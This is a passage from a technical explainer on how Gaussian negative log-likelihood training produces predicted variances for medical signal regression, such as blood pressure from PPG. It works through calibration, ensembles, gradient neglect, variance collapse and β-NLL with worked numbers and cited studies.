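# Gaussian Negative Log-Likelihood Uncertainty in Medical Signal Regression: Does Predicted Variance Track Real Error?

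## What does a predicted variance say about a medical estimate?

Medical signal regression means estimating a bodily quantity, such as blood pressure, blood glucose or heart rate, from a signal that a sensor records on or just under the skin. Neural networks now do much of this work. An ordinary network outputs only an estimate for each recording, but with a small change to its output layer and training, it can also output a variance that indicates how large the error in that estimate is likely to be. The usual method is to train the network to minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (GNLL), a loss that rises when errors are large for the predicted variance, and also when the variance is larger than the errors warrant. Researchers can check separately whether the predicted variances match the network's errors on people outside its training data.

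A smartwatch might record ten seconds of photoplethysmography (PPG), an optical measurement of the pulse through the skin. From this recording, a network estimates a systolic pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries at each heartbeat, of 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. The standard deviation is the square root of the predicted variance, which is 64 mmHg² here. The estimate and the variance define a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, centred at 120 mmHg, with a width set by the standard deviation. If that distribution is accurate, the true pressure has about a 68% probability of lying between 112 and 128 mmHg, and about a 95% probability of lying between 104 and 136 mmHg.

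A single comparison with a cuff cannot confirm or refute the predicted spread. If the cuff shows 131, the spread may still have been right, because errors of that size should occur occasionally. Testing it requires many recordings. Across those with a predicted spread of 8 mmHg, the root mean square error should be about 8 mmHg. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2026) note in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* that most measures of reliability describe populations of estimates, while clinicians often act on one measurement or a few.

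The spread matters most near a decision threshold. A clinician may want to know whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140 mmHg, a common threshold for hypertension. If the estimate is 120 with a spread of 8, the threshold is two and a half spreads away and the chance of exceeding it is under 1%. With a spread of 20, the chance is about 16%, and a second reading seems sensible. A device could also withhold the estimate when the spread is too wide. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviewed 53 papers on signals such as brain waves and the electrocardiogram, and found that 34% used uncertainty to reject difficult recordings. It found little research on how clinicians respond to a predicted uncertainty.

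### Signals, targets and uneven noise

PPG sensors shine light into the finger or wrist and measure how much passes through or comes back. Hospitals have used them since the 1980s in pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen and heart rate. Heart rate can be read fairly directly from the signal because each beat produces a pulse. Blood pressure is harder to estimate because a network has to infer it from the shape and timing of the pulse wave, which can differ considerably between two people with the same pressure. The electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes. Most uncertainty research on ECGs concerns classification, such as naming an abnormal rhythm, rather than regression, where the output is a number. Continuous glucose monitors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin every few minutes, and a typical regression task is to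 forecast the level about half an hour ahead.

A still wrist gives a clean pulse wave, but movement can leave almost nothing usable in the recording. A *homoscedastic* model uses the same noise level for every input, and that level can be estimated directly from the average error on a test set. GNLL training produces a *heteroscedastic* model, whose noise level changes with the input.

Bench and colleagues trained networks on PPG from surgical patients, whose systolic pressure, measured inside an artery, averaged 115 mmHg with a standard deviation of 19. On patients who were not in the training data, one of their larger networks had a mean absolute error of 12.41 mmHg. If the errors were Gaussian and the predicted spreads correct, those spreads would have to average between 15 and 16 mmHg, because the mean absolute error of a Gaussian is about 0.8 times its spread. A predicted spread of 8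 mmHg from this network would therefore mean that the expected error for that recording is about half the average.

### The right size and the right order

"Predicted variance tracks real error" can mean two things. One is that the model is *calibrated*. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, define a regression model as calibrated if, for every value of σ², the predictions with that variance have a mean squared error of σ². The other is that the model *ranks* recordings by error, so that those with larger predicted variances tend to have larger errors, even if the variances are too large or too small overall.

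Suppose half of a watch's recordings come from still wrists, where the network's root mean square error is 7 mmHg, and half from moving wrists, where it is 17 mmHg. The root mean square error over all recordings is then 13 mmHg, because the average of 7² and 17² is 13². Four ways of assigning spreads to these recordings give very different results.

| Predicted spreads | Still wrists (real error 7) | Moving wrists (real error 17) | Right size? | Right order? |
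|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 | 13 | Yes | No order at all |
| Matched | 7 | 17 | Yes | Yes |
| Halved | 3.5 | 8.5 | No, half the real error | Yes |
| Swapped | 17 | 7 | No | Reversed |

The constant spread meets the definition of calibration because every prediction has the same σ and the error across them is exactly 13 mmHg. But it doesn't help a clinician decide which reading to repeat. If the errors within each group are Gaussian, an interval of 13 mmHg either side of the estimate contains the true pressure for 94% of the recordings from still wrists but only 56% of those from moving wrists. Levi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own calibration score, which is a perfect zero for such a model, and recommend also reporting a second statistic that measures how much the predicted spreads vary.

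The halved spreads are too small, but multiplying them all by two would correct them. The swapped spreads can't be corrected so simply, yet they would pass a check of the overall average alone because their average variance is also 169.

Levi and colleagues found that predicted spreads can meet a looser definition of calibration even when they have no relation to the noise. This definition requires only that, over the whole dataset, the predicted distributions contain the true values as often as they should. In a synthetic problem, the researchers drew every predicted spread at random, applied a standard recalibration method, and found that expected and observed frequencies agreed almost perfectly.

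The measures researchers use divide the same way. Expected frequencies and likelihoods test the predicted distribution, according to *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024), while rank correlation and similar measures test whether uncertainty indicates how large the errors are. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of simulated materials, uses rank correlation to judge how informative an uncertainty is apart from its size, because scaling all the spreads by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged.

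Whether a predicted variance must be the right size, or only rank predictions correctly, depends on how it is used. In the 2023 preprint of their review, de Jong and colleagues observe that a system which hands doubtful cases to a clinician needs an uncertainty estimate that can identify highly accurate predictions. Good ranking is enough for that, provided someone sets the cut-off using real data. A spread that a clinician reads in mmHg, or that is used in a calculation like the one about the 140 threshold, must also be the right size.

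### From local error bars to biosignals

The method dates to 1994, when Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, gave a small network an extra output unit for the variance. Datasets don't list the true noise level of each input, so the GNLL uses the squared errors of the mean prediction as the target for this unit.

Nix and Weigend tested both the size and the order of predicted standard deviations. They generated data from a known curve with known, uneven Gaussian noise, trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000 new ones. Of the new errors, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.548 with absolute error, close to the 0.584 for the true noise level. Many individual errors in a noisy region are small by chance, so even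 an exact prediction of the noise level cannot correlate perfectly with single errors. A correlation of 0.5 in a medical study is therefore not in itself a sign of poor variance estimates.

Their other example was less tidy and closer to medical practice. The data came from a laser whose brightness fluctuates chaotically, and the measurement noise was only rounding error, so most of the network's error came from its own imperfect fit. On the training points, 69.4% of errors fell within one spread and 94.9% within two, which is almost ideal. The network was then tested on nearly 24,000 points of *held-out data*, which researchers keep back from training so that the network cannot have fitted them. There the shares dropped to 63.1% and 88.0%, and the correlation between spread and error fell from 0.557 to 0.366. A flexible network can follow its training points too closely, and spreads learned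 from the resulting small errors will be too narrow for new data, so predicted variance has to be tested on held-out data.

In the laser example, Nix and Weigend describe the variance as the sum of the system's noise and the model's misfit. Later work tried to separate the two. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the method to deep learning and treated the learned variance as *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or missing information in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. They distinguished it from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself and which more or better data could reduce.

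They estimated the epistemic part with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random units of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. The main alternative is a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts and uses the spread of their predictions as the estimate.

Kendall and Gal trained networks to estimate depth from photographs, using a quarter, a half and all of one dataset. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the fully trained network on a different set of photographs, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87, but the aleatoric variance fell from 0.485 to 0.461. The learned aleatoric variance therefore did not indicate that the photographs were unfamiliar. They derived their loss with a Gaussian but ran these experiments with a heavier-tailed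 Laplacian, so the result applies to GNLL by analogy. When they modelled each kind of uncertainty alone, the two ranked pixels in much the same way. That fits Nix and Weigend's view that the variance output absorbs some model error along with the noise.

For biosignals, distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty could help decide how to respond to an uncertain estimate. A disconnected electrode or a clipped signal destroys information. De Jong and colleagues class the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric because another expert could do no better with the same trace, so the signal has to be recorded again. Too few training patients or a change of hardware creates epistemic uncertainty, and a clinician's reading of the trace may then help. But they advise against building a device that chooses between these responses automatically, because current methods do not separate the two kinds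 of uncertainty cleanly, at least in classification. The split also depends on the system's design. Heavily filtering the signal before it reaches the network makes the task easier to learn but discards information, which reduces epistemic uncertainty and increases aleatoric uncertainty.

In regression, researchers now commonly add the predicted variance to the variance between networks. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues, 2026) estimates blood pressure from PPG with ensembles of five GNLL-trained networks. It averages the five predicted variances, then adds the variance of the five means. If each network predicts a standard deviation of 8 mmHg and their estimates are 116, 118, 120, 122 and 124 mmHg, the total variance is 64 plus 8, and the final standard deviation is about 8.5 mmHg. De Jong and colleagues recommend combining a learned variance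 with a deep ensemble for regression on biosignals generally.

### Patients in the training data and patients outside it

Holding data back is harder in medicine than it was with the laser because one patient supplies many recordings. A researcher who shuffles all the recordings before splitting them will put the same patients in both the training and test sets. The network can then learn to recognise a patient's pulse wave and associate it with that patient's usual blood pressure, which doesn't help it estimate the pressure of someone new. This is called a *seen-subject* split, while an *unseen-subject* split tests the network only on patients who are not in the training data.

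Bench and colleagues ran both on recordings from the same surgical database. Their seen-subject version has 1,293 patients, all of whom appear in training and in testing. The unseen-subject version trains on 1,158 patients and tests on 144 others. (The database labels the two "calib" and "calibfree", where calibration means having earlier data from the patient and has nothing to do with the calibration of uncertainty.)

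The same type of network had a mean absolute error in systolic pressure of 9.28 mmHg on seen subjects and 12.41 mmHg on unseen ones. Always guessing the training set's median pressure gives an error of about 14.9 mmHg for both groups. Compared with that baseline, the network reduced error by 38% for seen subjects and 17% for unseen ones.

A variance learned from familiar patients could be right for them and too small for anyone else, and a seen-subject test would not reveal this. The number of patients also limits what a test can establish. The unseen-subject test set holds 57,600 recordings, an average of 400 per patient, and if the network misjudges one patient's pulse wave, it may make nearly the same error across that patient's recordings. The fairer test depends on the product. A seen-subject result has some relevance to a device that adapts to its owner through earlier cuff readings,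 but only the unseen-subject result applies to a watch that estimates blood pressure without them.

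## How does the Gaussian loss teach a network the size of its errors?

The GNLL needs no labels for the variance, as Kendall and Gal stress, because it compares the whole predicted distribution with the reference value. A network that predicts a variance too large or too small for its errors therefore has a higher loss, even if its estimates are as accurate as possible.

### From the bell curve to the loss

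Suppose that, for a recording x, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Under the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, a reference pressure y has the probability density

p(y | x) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

The density is high if the reference pressure lies near the centre of a narrow curve, and very low if it lies far outside one. Maximum likelihood training searches for the network weights that make the reference pressures in the training set as probable as possible. If the errors on different recordings are independent, their joint density is the product of the individual densities, and taking the natural logarithm turns that product into a sum. (Several hundred recordings from one patient strain the assumption.) Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, which for one recording is

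−log p(y | x) = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π

The constant ½ log 2π is about 0.92 whatever the network predicts, so *GaussianNLLLoss* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, omits it by default. The remaining terms are the GNLL. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) also drop the factors of ½, which doubles the loss but doesn't change which predictions minimize it.

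The error term, (y − μ)²/(2σ²), is large when the error is large compared with the predicted spread. A network trained on this term alone would not learn the size of its errors, because it could bring the term close to zero by predicting an enormous variance for every recording. The log term, ½ log σ², prevents this by rising with the variance. Predicting a tiny variance doesn't help either. As the variance approaches zero, the log term falls without limit, but the error term grows much faster unless the estimate is exactly right.

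When the watch estimates 120 mmHg and the cuff shows 131, a predicted spread of 8 mmHg gives a log term of 2.08 and an error term of 0.95, for a loss of 3.02. A spread of 4 gives 5.17, and a spread of 20 gives 3.15. The loss for this error is lowest, at 2.90, when the spread is 11, the size of the error itself. Predicting too small a spread raises the loss more than predicting one too large by the same factor. A spread of half the root mean square error raises the average loss 0.81 above its minimum, while a spread of twice that error raises it by 0.32.

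*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends the log-likelihood as a training criterion because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that no predicted distribution scores better than the true one when scores are averaged over the values that occur. A network therefore cannot improve its average score by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

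### How the two outputs learn

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each output rose slightly, then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For the mean, this rate of change is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

In the watch example, the gradient with respect to μ is −11/64, or −0.17. It is negative because a higher estimate would lower the loss, so training pushes μ up towards 131. If the predicted spread were 16 instead of 8, the same error would give −0.04, a quarter as large. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), a study of datasets in which some target values are rare, notes that a large variance directly suppresses the update to the mean. This is useful when the variance reflects real noise, since a recording ruined by movement then has little influence on the fit. Nix and Weigend compare the effect to weighted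 regression. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that it can also leave difficult but clean examples badly fitted.

The variance is easier to follow through its logarithm, s = log σ². The loss becomes ½s + ½(y − μ)² exp(−s), and its derivative, treating the error as fixed, is

∂L/∂s = ½ (1 − (y − μ)² / σ²)

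The sign depends only on whether the squared error is larger or smaller than the predicted variance. For an error of 11 and a spread of 8, the derivative is −0.45, so training raises the variance. For an error of 3 it is +0.43, and training lowers it. (Differentiating with respect to σ² itself gives (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴), which is zero at the same point.)

One recording isn't enough to determine the variance, because an error of 3 may be due to chance. But a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a push from one recording also changes the predicted variance σ² for similar recordings. Over many such recordings, the upward and downward pushes cancel when σ² equals the recordings' average squared error.

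### What the variance settles on

Hold the mean at μ(x) and write E[· | x] for the average over all the reference values that occur with input x. Setting the average derivative to zero gives the best variance:

σ²(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x]

A network that reached this value at every input would be calibrated and would rank inputs correctly by their expected squared error. The errors don't have to be Gaussian for this to hold, because the average loss depends on the error distribution only through the expected squared error. The Gaussian assumption matters later, when someone turns the predicted spread into an interval or a probability.

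If the network has a single variance for all inputs, the best value is the mean squared error over the training set. *Variational Variance* (Stirn and Knowles, 2021) describes this case as a two-step procedure that first fits the mean by ordinary least squares, then sets the variance to the average squared error that remains. When the variance depends on x, the network has to learn the average squared error as a function of x, even though usually no two recordings are exactly alike.

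To see what goes into the expected squared error, let f(x) be the average reference pressure among recordings that look like x, and let ε be the remaining variation, which averages to zero. Then y − μ(x) is ε plus f(x) − μ(x). When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, leaving

σ²(x) = Var(ε | x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The noise variance, Var(ε | x), includes much more than sensor noise. If two patients produce the same pulse wave, one at 110 mmHg and the other at 130 mmHg, the best estimate for both is 120 mmHg, and the variance is 100 mmHg² even with perfect sensors. Errors in the reference pressure also add to the variance.

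The other part is the squared bias, which comes from the network's failure to learn f(x). In *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derive the same sum and conclude that the method overestimates aleatoric uncertainty. They propose estimating the noise in each label separately, though by their own analysis this removes only part of the excess.

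Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show the effect on synthetic data. The curve in their example oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and varies smoothly on the right, where there is a lot. Their networks did not recover the oscillations, partly because of regularisation (constraints that keep a network's fit smooth), and they predicted a variance far above the true noise on the left.

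Including the bias in the variance is a serious fault if the goal is to measure a sensor's noise. But a clinician wants to know how far the estimate is likely to be from the true value, so for that purpose the variance should include the bias. Suppose that in a group of recordings the noise has a standard deviation of 6 mmHg and the network's estimates are 8 mmHg too low. The variance that minimizes the loss is 36 + 64 = 100, so the predicted standard deviation is 10 mmHg, which is the root mean square error.

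The interval is still in the wrong place, though, because a variance can account for the size of a bias but not its direction. If the noise is Gaussian, an interval of 10 mmHg either side of the estimate contains about 63% of the reference pressures instead of 68%, and nearly all of the rest lie above it.

The average in E[· | x] also runs over the training data, so its value depends on which patients are in them. For example, a pulse shape might occur in two groups of patients that the network can't tell apart, with a root mean square error of 5 mmHg in one group and 15 mmHg in the other. If the first group supplies 90% of the training recordings with that shape, the best variance is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 225 = 45 mmHg², a standard deviation of 6.7 mmHg. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, the real root mean square error for that shape is 14.3 mmHg, but the network still outputs 6.7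 mmHg because its input is the same.

For an input unlike anything in training, the loss doesn't constrain the predicted variance, which depends on how the network extrapolates. The derivation also treats the mean as given, so it doesn't account for the overfitting in the laser example.

### Clean windows and disturbed windows

A simple example shows how much a variance that changes with the input lowers the loss. Half of the windows, the short stretches of signal that the network reads, are clean, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. Movement has disturbed the other half, whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The errors average zero in both groups. A single shared variance would be the average of 25 and 225, which is 125.

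| Predicted spreads | Clean windows (real error 5) | Disturbed windows (real error 15) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 5 | 15 | 2.66 |
| Shared | 11.2 | 11.2 | 2.91 |
| Doubled | 10 | 30 | 2.98 |
| Halved | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.47 |
| Swapped | 15 | 5 | 4.44 |

When a predicted variance equals the mean squared error of its group, the error term averages ½. The shared variance therefore gives an average loss of ½ log 125 + ½ = 2.91. Separate variances give 2.11 for the clean windows and 3.21 for the disturbed ones, or 2.66 on average. Because the loss is logarithmic, this improvement of 0.26 means that the matched distributions give the true pressures a density about 29% higher on a geometric average.

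The doubled and halved spreads both rank the windows correctly, but they score worse than a constant spread that treats every window the same. The loss combines size and order in one number, and here getting the size wrong by a factor of two outweighs the benefit of getting the order right.

Suppose training has reached the shared variance of 125. The average derivative with respect to s is then +0.4 for the clean windows and −0.4 for the disturbed ones. These cancel, so raising or lowering every predicted variance together does not reduce the loss. The loss can fall only if the network finds a feature of the signal, such as irregular pulse shapes, that separates the two groups.

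A feature that separates clean from disturbed windows imperfectly brings only part of the benefit. If the network classifies 80% of each group correctly, the mean squared error is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 225 = 65 for the windows it classifies as clean and 185 for those it classifies as disturbed. The best spreads are then 8.1 and 13.6 mmHg, and the average loss is 2.85. Both spreads are calibrated, but a clean window misclassified as disturbed gets a spread of 13.6 mmHg.

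Once the network predicts different variances for clean and disturbed windows, their errors also affect the predicted mean differently. The gradient with respect to the mean divides each error by the predicted variance, which is 25 for clean windows and 225 for disturbed ones, so an error of 1 mmHg on a clean window counts nine times as much as the same error on a disturbed one.

### Building the variance output

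In the usual design, most of the network is a shared trunk that turns the signal into a list of features. Two small output layers, or heads, then compute the mean and the variance from these features. Moulaeifard and colleagues use this design to predict blood pressure, with a deep convolutional network that reads ten seconds of PPG as 1,250 samples. The variance output adds almost no computation to each prediction.

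Designers can choose how much the mean and variance heads share. Features that are good for estimating pressure may be poor for recognising an unreliable signal. Nix and Weigend gave the variance unit a separate hidden layer, connected to both the raw input and the features used for the mean, and reported worse results without it. They recommended entirely separate hidden units when the mean and the noise depend on the input in unrelated ways.

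A variance must be positive, but a network's raw output can be any number. Kendall and Gal treat the raw output as s = log σ², so σ² = exp(s) is always positive. The loss then multiplies by exp(−s) instead of dividing by σ², which avoids a division by zero. Nix and Weigend's exponential output unit also kept the variance positive.

The common alternative is the *softplus* function, log(1 + exp(ξ)), where ξ is the raw output. It is almost equal to ξ when ξ is large and close to exp(ξ) when ξ is very negative. Both forms can represent the same variances, but softplus needs a much larger raw output to represent a large variance. To predict a variance of 125 mmHg², ξ has to be about 125, whereas s has to be only 4.8. Rescaling the pressures to a standard deviation of one before training removes most of that difference.

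Either form allows variances very close to zero, so programmers usually add a floor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add 0.000001 to the softplus output, and PyTorch by default replaces any variance below 0.000001 with that value. PyTorch ignores this replacement when it calculates gradients, so training can still raise a variance that has fallen below the floor. *SNAP-UQ* (2025), a method for very small devices, also combines softplus with a floor. It uses softplus rather than a direct log-variance output because the softplus derivative shrinks when ξ is very negative, which damps the gradients.

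These floors do little more than prevent numerical failures. If the programmer has rescaled the pressures from a standard deviation of 19 mmHg to 1, a variance of 0.000001 corresponds to a spread of about 0.02 mmHg, far below the error of any blood pressure monitor. In the laser experiment, Nix and Weigend instead set the minimum variance to 0.25 because their instrument rounded its readings by up to 0.5 units. A blood pressure network could similarly base its floor on the known error of its reference device.

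A network can also learn the limits on its predicted variance during training. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes networks that output a log-variance between soft upper and lower bounds that the ensemble learns jointly. These bounds keep any one network from becoming far too confident or far too uncertain.

### Combining several networks

The usual way to combine an ensemble's outputs, adding the average predicted variance to the variance of the means, follows from the *law of total variance*. Imagine choosing one of the M networks at random and then drawing a pressure from its Gaussian. The result varies because each Gaussian has some width, and also because the networks have different centres. The total variance is the sum of the two contributions:

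σ²_total = average of σ_m² + average of (μ_m − μ̄)²

Here μ_m and σ_m² are the outputs of network m, and μ̄ is the average of the means. Five networks might give these outputs for one recording:

| Network | Mean (mmHg) | Spread (mmHg) | Variance | Squared distance from 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 7 | 49 | 4 |
| 2 | 121 | 8 | 64 | 1 |
| 3 | 119 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 10 | 100 | 36 |
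| 5 | 116 | 6 | 36 | 16 |
| Average | 120 | | 66 | 11.6 |

The total variance is 66 + 11.6 = 77.6, and the final estimate is 120 mmHg with a spread of 8.8 mmHg. If the five means were instead 104, 113, 120, 127 and 136, with the same predicted variances, the variance of the means would be 122 and the final spread 13.7 mmHg. The exact combined distribution is a mixture of five Gaussians, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which makes intervals easier to compute.

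Monte Carlo dropout uses the same formula, and Bench and colleagues apply it to both methods in their blood pressure study. An ensemble trained on squared error alone has no predicted variances to average, so its uncertainty estimate comes only from the disagreement among its members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that disagreement measured uncertainty worse than a variance learned with the GNLL.

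Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes the networks share. A shared error that lowered all five estimates by 8 mmHg would leave the variance of their means unchanged. The networks usually train on the same data, so their disagreement doesn't show how the estimates would change with a different sample of patients. To measure this missing variation, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks from 10 random starts on each of 20 simulated datasets. An ordinary ensemble of ten showed less variation than the full set, and they advise treating such epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

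On familiar recordings, the sum can instead be too large. The average squared error of the individual networks equals the squared error of their averaged estimate plus the variance of their means. If each network's predicted variance matches its expected squared error, the average of 66 in the example already includes the 11.6 of disagreement. The averaged estimate then has an expected squared error of 66 − 11.6 = 54.4, so its spread should be 7.4 mmHg, not 8.8. Adding the disagreement is better justified for recordings unlike the training data, where the networks may diverge without predicting larger variances.

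## Why can training give a poor mean or a false variance?

A network that minimised the GNLL exactly, over all future patients, would predict a variance equal to its expected squared error. Training can fall short of this in two ways. In *gradient neglect*, the network assigns large variances to recordings it fits badly at first, which reduces the influence of those recordings on the mean, so the fit stays bad. In *variance collapse*, a flexible network fits its training recordings so closely that it learns its variance from errors much smaller than those it makes on new patients.

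### How badly fitted recordings lose their influence

Suppose that early in training a network has typical errors of 5 mmHg on common pulse shapes and 20 mmHg on an unusual shape it has not yet learned. The unusual recordings are clean, so a better fit would bring their errors down to 5 mmHg too. The variance output adapts quickly and soon predicts standard deviations of 5 and 20 mmHg. The gradient for the mean divides each error by the variance, so a typical unusual recording contributes 20/400, or 0.05, while a typical common one contributes 5/25, or 0.2. With squared error, their contributions would be proportional to their errors, 20 and 5.

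The imbalance grows as the network gets better at the common shapes. If their errors fall to 2.5 mmHg and the predicted variance falls to match, their pull doubles to 0.4. Seitzer and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect and show it on a sine wave, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the GNLL, part of the wave was still unfitted after 10 million. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, didn't help, and no configuration brought the root mean square error below 0.1, which is ten times the noise level.

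The network first fits roughly a straight line through the wave and raises the variance to match the errors. This state is fairly stable because the wave lies above the line as often as below it, so the errors largely cancel in their effects on the mean. Random variation between training batches eventually disrupts this balance, and the network begins to follow the wave at one end. The variance there drops towards the noise variance of 0.0001. Where the fit is still flat, the variance stays near 0.08, the mean square of the wave, so an error of a given size counts 800 times less there. Seitzer and colleagues also express these weights as the chance of drawing a point for training, which fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 in the unfitted region.

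The stalled fit is far from the minimum of the GNLL. On the flat stretch, the average loss without the constant is about −0.8, while the correct curve would give −4.1.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) reproduced the failure in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* and suggested another reason for it, which is that the loss probably has many local minima. In their simplest example, 100 values lie around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has one mean for all 200 values but a separate variance for each group. The loss has a local minimum with the mean near 2 and a very large variance for the group around 5. It has a lower minimum with the mean near 5 and a very large variance for the group around 2. Gradient descent that starts with the mean near 2 stays there. Squared error has a single minimum,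 at 3.5.

GNLL training gives recordings with a large predicted variance less influence on the mean. This suits truly noisy recordings, but early in training a large variance may only mean that the fit is still poor. In a simulated task of predicting how an object will move, Seitzer and colleagues found that GNLL training effectively ignored a fraction of the data, and that these were the most important cases to model correctly. In blood pressure estimation, training could similarly neglect patients with clean but unusual pulse waves.

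The loss of accuracy also appears on ordinary benchmarks. Seitzer and colleagues compared training methods on 12 datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of mostly small tables on subjects such as concrete strength and energy use. In root mean square error, GNLL training was statistically tied with the best method on five datasets, while squared-error training was tied with the best on all 12. On the energy data, the error was 2.25 with GNLL training and 0.92 with squared-error training.

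### How the variance collapses

A network with enough parameters can fit some training recordings exactly. For those recordings, only the log term of the loss remains. This term is 0 at a predicted spread of 1, −2.3 at 0.1 and −6.9 at 0.001, with no lower limit. One exact fit is enough to send the whole loss towards minus infinity, as Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroscedastic Regression*. Their later paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), proves that without regularisation the loss has no finite minimum if the mean and variance functions are completely flexible. If the variance has a floor, the loss for an exactly fitted recording is lowest there, where the predicted uncertainty is almost zero.

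The predicted variance can be badly wrong even when the network is far from fitting the training data exactly. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 mmHg on the training recordings and 8 mmHg on the test recordings. A network that has matched its variance to the training errors predicts a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, so its nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 mmHg either side of the estimate. This is only 0.98 standard deviations of the test error, so if the errors are Gaussian, the interval contains about 67% of the reference pressures.

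Probabilities near a threshold are wrong by a much larger factor. For an estimate of 128 mmHg, this network would give about a 0.1% chance that the true pressure is above 140 mmHg, when the real chance is nearly 7%.

Medical datasets make such a gap between training and test errors likely. For example, 1,000 patients with 400 recordings each supply 400,000 training examples but only 1,000 examples of how pulse shape and pressure vary from person to person, which is few enough for a large network to memorise.

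Regularisation usually means adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues use one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the variance, with weights φ, and minimise

ρ · GNLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

ρ sets how much training favors fitting the data over keeping the weights small, and γ sets how much of the penalty on large weights applies to the mean network. Both lie between 0 and 1. The researchers trained networks over a grid of ρ and γ values and found a few distinct kinds of result.

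| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both networks | Flat | Flat |
| Mostly on the mean network | Flat or too smooth | Follows individual training errors |
| Very weak, or mostly on the variance network | Passes through nearly every training point | Close to zero |
| Intermediate | Follows the main trend | Follows the noise level |

The changes between these results were often abrupt. At some settings, some networks fit the data too closely and others too smoothly, even though they differed only in their random starting weights. A deep ensemble trained at such a setting would combine both kinds of fit.

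Wong-Toi and colleagues also prove that the loss remains unbounded if only one of the functions is penalised. Even a model that predicts 120 mmHg for every recording is exactly right when the reference pressure is 120 mmHg, and an unpenalised variance network can shrink its variance at just those recordings.

### Changing the gradients

The best-known remedy for gradient neglect is *β-NLL*, which Seitzer and colleagues propose. It multiplies each recording's loss by a power of the predicted variance:

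stop[σ^(2β)] · (½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²))

The stop operation makes the training program treat the multiplier as a constant when it calculates gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary GNLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. For the two pulse shapes in the earlier example, the typical pulls are:

| β | Unusual shape (error and spread 20) | Common shape (error and spread 5) |
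|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 |

At β = 0.5, every group of recordings has equal influence on the training of the mean, as long as the predicted spreads match the errors. The gradient for the variance is still zero where the variance equals the average squared error, so in principle a flexible enough network would end with the same mean and variance at any β.

With β = 0.5, networks fitted the sine wave at learning rates and network sizes where the GNLL had failed. The root mean square error fell from 2.25 to 1.12 on the UCI energy data and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 in a simulated robot-arm task, but it rose from 1.22 to 2.35 on the UCI yacht data. In estimating depth from photographs, the error fell slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the average log-likelihood, for which higher is better, dropped from −4.52 to −7.50. Seitzer and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a starting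 point and say that the right β depends on the task. A higher β gives truly noisy recordings more influence on the mean.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, go further and remove the variance's influence on the mean altogether. Their loss is

½(y − μ)² + ½ log σ² + (y − stop[μ])²/(2σ²)

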